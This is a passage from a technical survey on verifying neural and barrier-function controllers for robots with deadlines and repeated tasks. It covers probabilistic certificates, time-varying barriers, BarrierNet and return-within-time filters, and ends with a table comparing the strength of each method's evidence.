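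Shorter trips are easier to learn, but splitting a trip into them can weaken the guarantee because the bounds for the parts are multiplied. For a trip two rooms to the right, the bound was 57.7 per cent with a single edge and 53.6 per cent (0.751 × 0.714) with a stop in the room between.

Žikelić and colleagues also showed how to prove a higher probability of success with the same certificate. If V is at most 1 at the start and at least λ on unsafe states, the original argument limits the probability of failure to 1/λ. If V also shrinks on average by a factor γ < 1 at each step and cannot rise by more than c in one step, a run needs at least N = (λ − 1)/c steps, rounded down, to become unsafe, and the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. With λ = 100, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, N is 198, and the proven success probability rises from 99 to about 99.86 per cent. Every certificate that satisfies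 the original conditions also shrinks in this way for some γ.

CLAPS requires a graph without loops, so it cannot handle repeated tasks such as a patrol. Later work by Henzinger and colleagues, including two members of the CLAPS team, covers repeated tasks with noise, but its search requires polynomial controllers. Another later result, the chain of five docking certificates, has a similar structure but applies to a system without noise, so each stage is certain to succeed and extra stages do not weaken the guarantee.

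### Deadlines as shrinking regions

Signal temporal logic adds time limits to "always" and "eventually". For example, ◇[0,5] p means that p holds at some time in the next five seconds, and □[2,4] p means that p holds the whole time between two and four seconds from now. Each basic statement p has the form h(x) ≥ 0, so h(x) also measures the margin by which p holds. These values are combined into a single number for the whole formula, called its robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

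A deadline makes liveness easier to verify in one respect, because a robot that has not arrived by then has failed. Methods that follow the closed loop for a fixed time can therefore check whether the robot always arrives in time. Manganaris and colleagues describe one such method by Hashemi and colleagues (2023), who built a network that computes a run's robustness from its initial state, then used a neural network verifier to search for initial states with negative robustness. This can formally verify a neural controller, but the computation grows with the deadline, as it does for any method that unrolls the loop.

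In 2019 Lindemann and Dimarogonas put the deadline into a control barrier function that changes with time. For example, suppose a robot on a line starts at x = 0 and must be within 1 metre of x = −5 after at most five seconds. The function h = 1 − |x + 5| is non-negative at the target, but equals −4 at the start. Adding γ(t) = 5 − t gives

b(x, t) = h(x) + γ(t) = 6 − t − |x + 5|.

At the start, b is 1. A filter that keeps b ≥ 0 keeps the robot within 6 − t metres of −5, and so within 1 metre at the deadline.

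Such a filter can run out of admissible actions. Suppose the robot's top speed is 0.9 metres per second and the filter requires db/dt ≥ −b. The robot must then approach the target at a speed of at least 1 − b. If it always moves at this minimum speed, b equals e⁻ᵗ, and the required speed exceeds 0.9 after 2.3 seconds. The task is still possible, since the robot has five seconds to cover four metres. Using γ(t) = 4.25 − 0.85t avoids the problem because the required speed then never exceeds 0.85.

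Two deadlines can also conflict. Suppose the robot must next be within 1 metre of x = 5 by the fifteenth second. If the permitted range around 5 starts at 6 metres and shrinks steadily to 1, it stops overlapping the first range after about one second. If the second range starts at 13 metres instead, the two still meet at x = −4 at the first deadline. The filter can then drop the first barrier, and the robot has time to reach the second target.

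### Training the barriers

In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to make these choices. BarrierNet, the controller's final layer, solves a quadratic program with barrier constraints. The solution is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the networks that supply the program's parameters. One network sets the functions γ from the starting state, under rules that keep the permitted regions overlapping until each deadline. Another outputs a proposed action. A third adjusts how quickly each barrier function may fall as the robot moves.

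Training maximises the robustness of a combined requirement that the robot complete the task, respect its action limits, and keep a positive margin in a condition that ensures the quadratic program has a solution.

In the first test, a simulated robot controls its acceleration. It must reach one region within two seconds and another between two and five seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. Average robustness peaked at about 0.45 when the permitted rates of fall were constant during each run, 0.6 when they could change, and 0.7 when training also rewarded feasibility. Without the feasibility reward, the robot exceeded its action limits at some stages of training. An untrained filter with random settings reached the first region but missed the second. In another test, a simulated vehicle with steering completed its task among three obstacles in all ten plotted runs.

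A theorem states that the robot will complete its task if the quadratic program always has a solution, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training only encourages this and cannot guarantee it. The theorem also assumes continuous control, whereas the controller updates its action every 0.1 seconds, so a violation can occur between updates. With constant rates, several runs passed through an obstacle even though the controller included a barrier for it. The evidence that the trained controllers succeed therefore comes only from simulation. The method also excludes nested requirements such as "always eventually", so it does not apply to endless patrols.

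### Returning within a fixed time

van Wijk and colleagues (October 2026) studied a repeated task with a deadline, in which a system may leave a set C but must return within a time T, again and again. They proved that this is possible from every state in C exactly when C lies inside the set of states from which some choice of actions reaches C within T. The argument is induction with a whole trip in place of a single step, because each return ends at a state from which the next can begin.

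One example is a drone that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. It can measure its position only where sin x ≥ 0, which means between 0 and π, between 2π and 3π, and so on. It may go without a measurement for at most T = π. The drone starts at 0 and its goal is 9π/2, in the middle of the third region. A filter that never lets the drone leave these regions would keep it in the first one. If the drone may leave for up to T, it can reach the goal, because at full speed it crosses each gap in exactly π time units, though any shorter limit would make the crossing impossible.

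To enforce the limit on an existing controller, van Wijk and colleagues use a backup controller that can bring the system back to C in a time T_b shorter than T. The filter works as follows:

1. A clock measures how long the system has been outside C, and resets when it returns.
2. Until the clock reaches T − T_b, the original controller chooses the actions. A barrier filter changes them only if necessary to ensure that the backup could still have the system in C after a time T_b.
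3. When the clock reaches T − T_b, the backup takes over and brings the system back in the remaining time.

The barrier function for step 2 is the value that h would have after a time T_b under the backup controller, where h is non-negative on C. In the drone example, suppose the backup flies to the nearest region at full speed, which takes at most π/2. With T = π, the original controller has π/2 time units after leaving a region, just enough to reach the middle of the gap, and the backup might then turn the drone round. With T = 4, the drone gets past the middle before the backup takes over and carries it forward. (The theorem requires a smooth backup controller, so in practice each region would need its own.)

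Van Wijk and colleagues also simulated a racing drone in a vertical plane, with six state variables. It had to fly through two gates and never go more than six seconds without seeing at least one of seven beacons. The backup controller needed 2.2 of those seconds, which left 3.8 for the original controller. The backup took over twice, climbing once and descending once to bring a beacon into view, and the drone flew through both gates.

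The guarantee assumes that the model is exact and that some allowed action always satisfies the barrier condition. The published proof covers only one set and one backup, but the drone has a separate set and backup for each beacon. The simulation included no neural network, although the filter would work with one. The theorem does not guarantee that the drone passes the gates.

This approach suits a robot that must regularly return to a charger. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the robot also needs another objective, or it could stay at the charger. Here the original controller supplies that objective. But the method does not solve the two-ended patrol by itself, because the controller still needs a record of which end comes next.

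### Functions that improve only now and then

Recurrence can also simplify proofs of stability and safety. *Recurrent* Lyapunov functions, which Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, adapt for tracking errors, do not have to fall at every moment. From each state x, there only has to be some time t, no later than a fixed τ, at which

e^(αt) V(x(t)) ≤ V(x),

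where α > 0 sets the average rate of decrease. The run must also be back in the region under study at that time.

The distance to the target can then serve as V even if it rises at first. For example, if the distance after time t is at most 5e⁻ᵗ times the initial distance, it may grow almost fivefold at the start, but with α = 0.5 the inequality holds by t = 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. The check must follow runs over this whole period, so it loses some of the advantage of a one-step condition, as k-induction does.

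A recurrent control barrier function allows a run to leave the set where the function is non-negative, provided that some choice of actions brings it back within time τ. This alone does not prove safety, because the run might enter an unsafe state while outside the set. One remedy is to require that no run can reach an unsafe state from the set within time τ.

Liu and Mallada use these ideas to transfer a safety proof from a simple model to a more complicated machine. Suppose the simple model treats a drone as a point that can change its velocity at once. Let h be its distance from a wall, and let the filter require dh/dt ≥ −αh. The real drone follows the requested velocity with an error that is at most M e^(−βt) times the initial error e₀. If β > α, the drone never hits the wall as long as

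h(0) ≥ M e₀/(β − α).

With M = 2, α = 1 and β = 3, a drone one metre from the wall can have an initial velocity error of up to 1 metre per second. Liu and Mallada support their theorem with a small simulation. If disturbances prevent the error from vanishing, they aim for the weaker guarantee that the system stays within a slightly enlarged safe set.

### Neural controllers for general repeated tasks

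The evidence for the different kinds of task compares as follows:

| Task | Controller | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rooms, with noise | one network per trip | formal proof, success probability at least 33 per cent |
| Staged spacecraft docking, without noise | one network per stage | formal proof for the exact model |
| Deadlines, by following the loop forward | one network | formal verification up to the deadline |
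| Deadlines, with trained barriers | networks and a quadratic program | simulation, and a theorem that assumes the program always has a solution |
| Return within T | any controller with a filter | theorem for an exact model, tested in simulation without a neural network |
| General repeated tasks | neural network | no formal verification found |

The last row is based on a limited search, so such a proof may exist. It might be in the 2025 workshop paper by Wang, Bai and colleagues, which Murali and colleagues drew on.

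The conditions for such a proof are already known. Abate lists proof rules for safety, reachability, recurrence and all omega-regular properties. But the work he describes on training controllers and certificates together covers only finite combinations of reachability, safety and invariance, and he calls for software that covers more. Manganaris and colleagues also find that certificate methods are typically limited to invariance and stability.

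Reinforcement learning can train policies for repeated tasks, but it does not prove that the trained policies will complete them. Some methods guarantee that an optimal policy has the highest possible chance of success, but training may not produce an optimal policy. Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2022 result that, for all but the simplest formulas in linear temporal logic, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of interactions with an unknown environment. Abate and colleagues obtained certificates from value functions for every major class of temporal property and confirmed the success probabilities with a separate model checker, but only on a finite grid.
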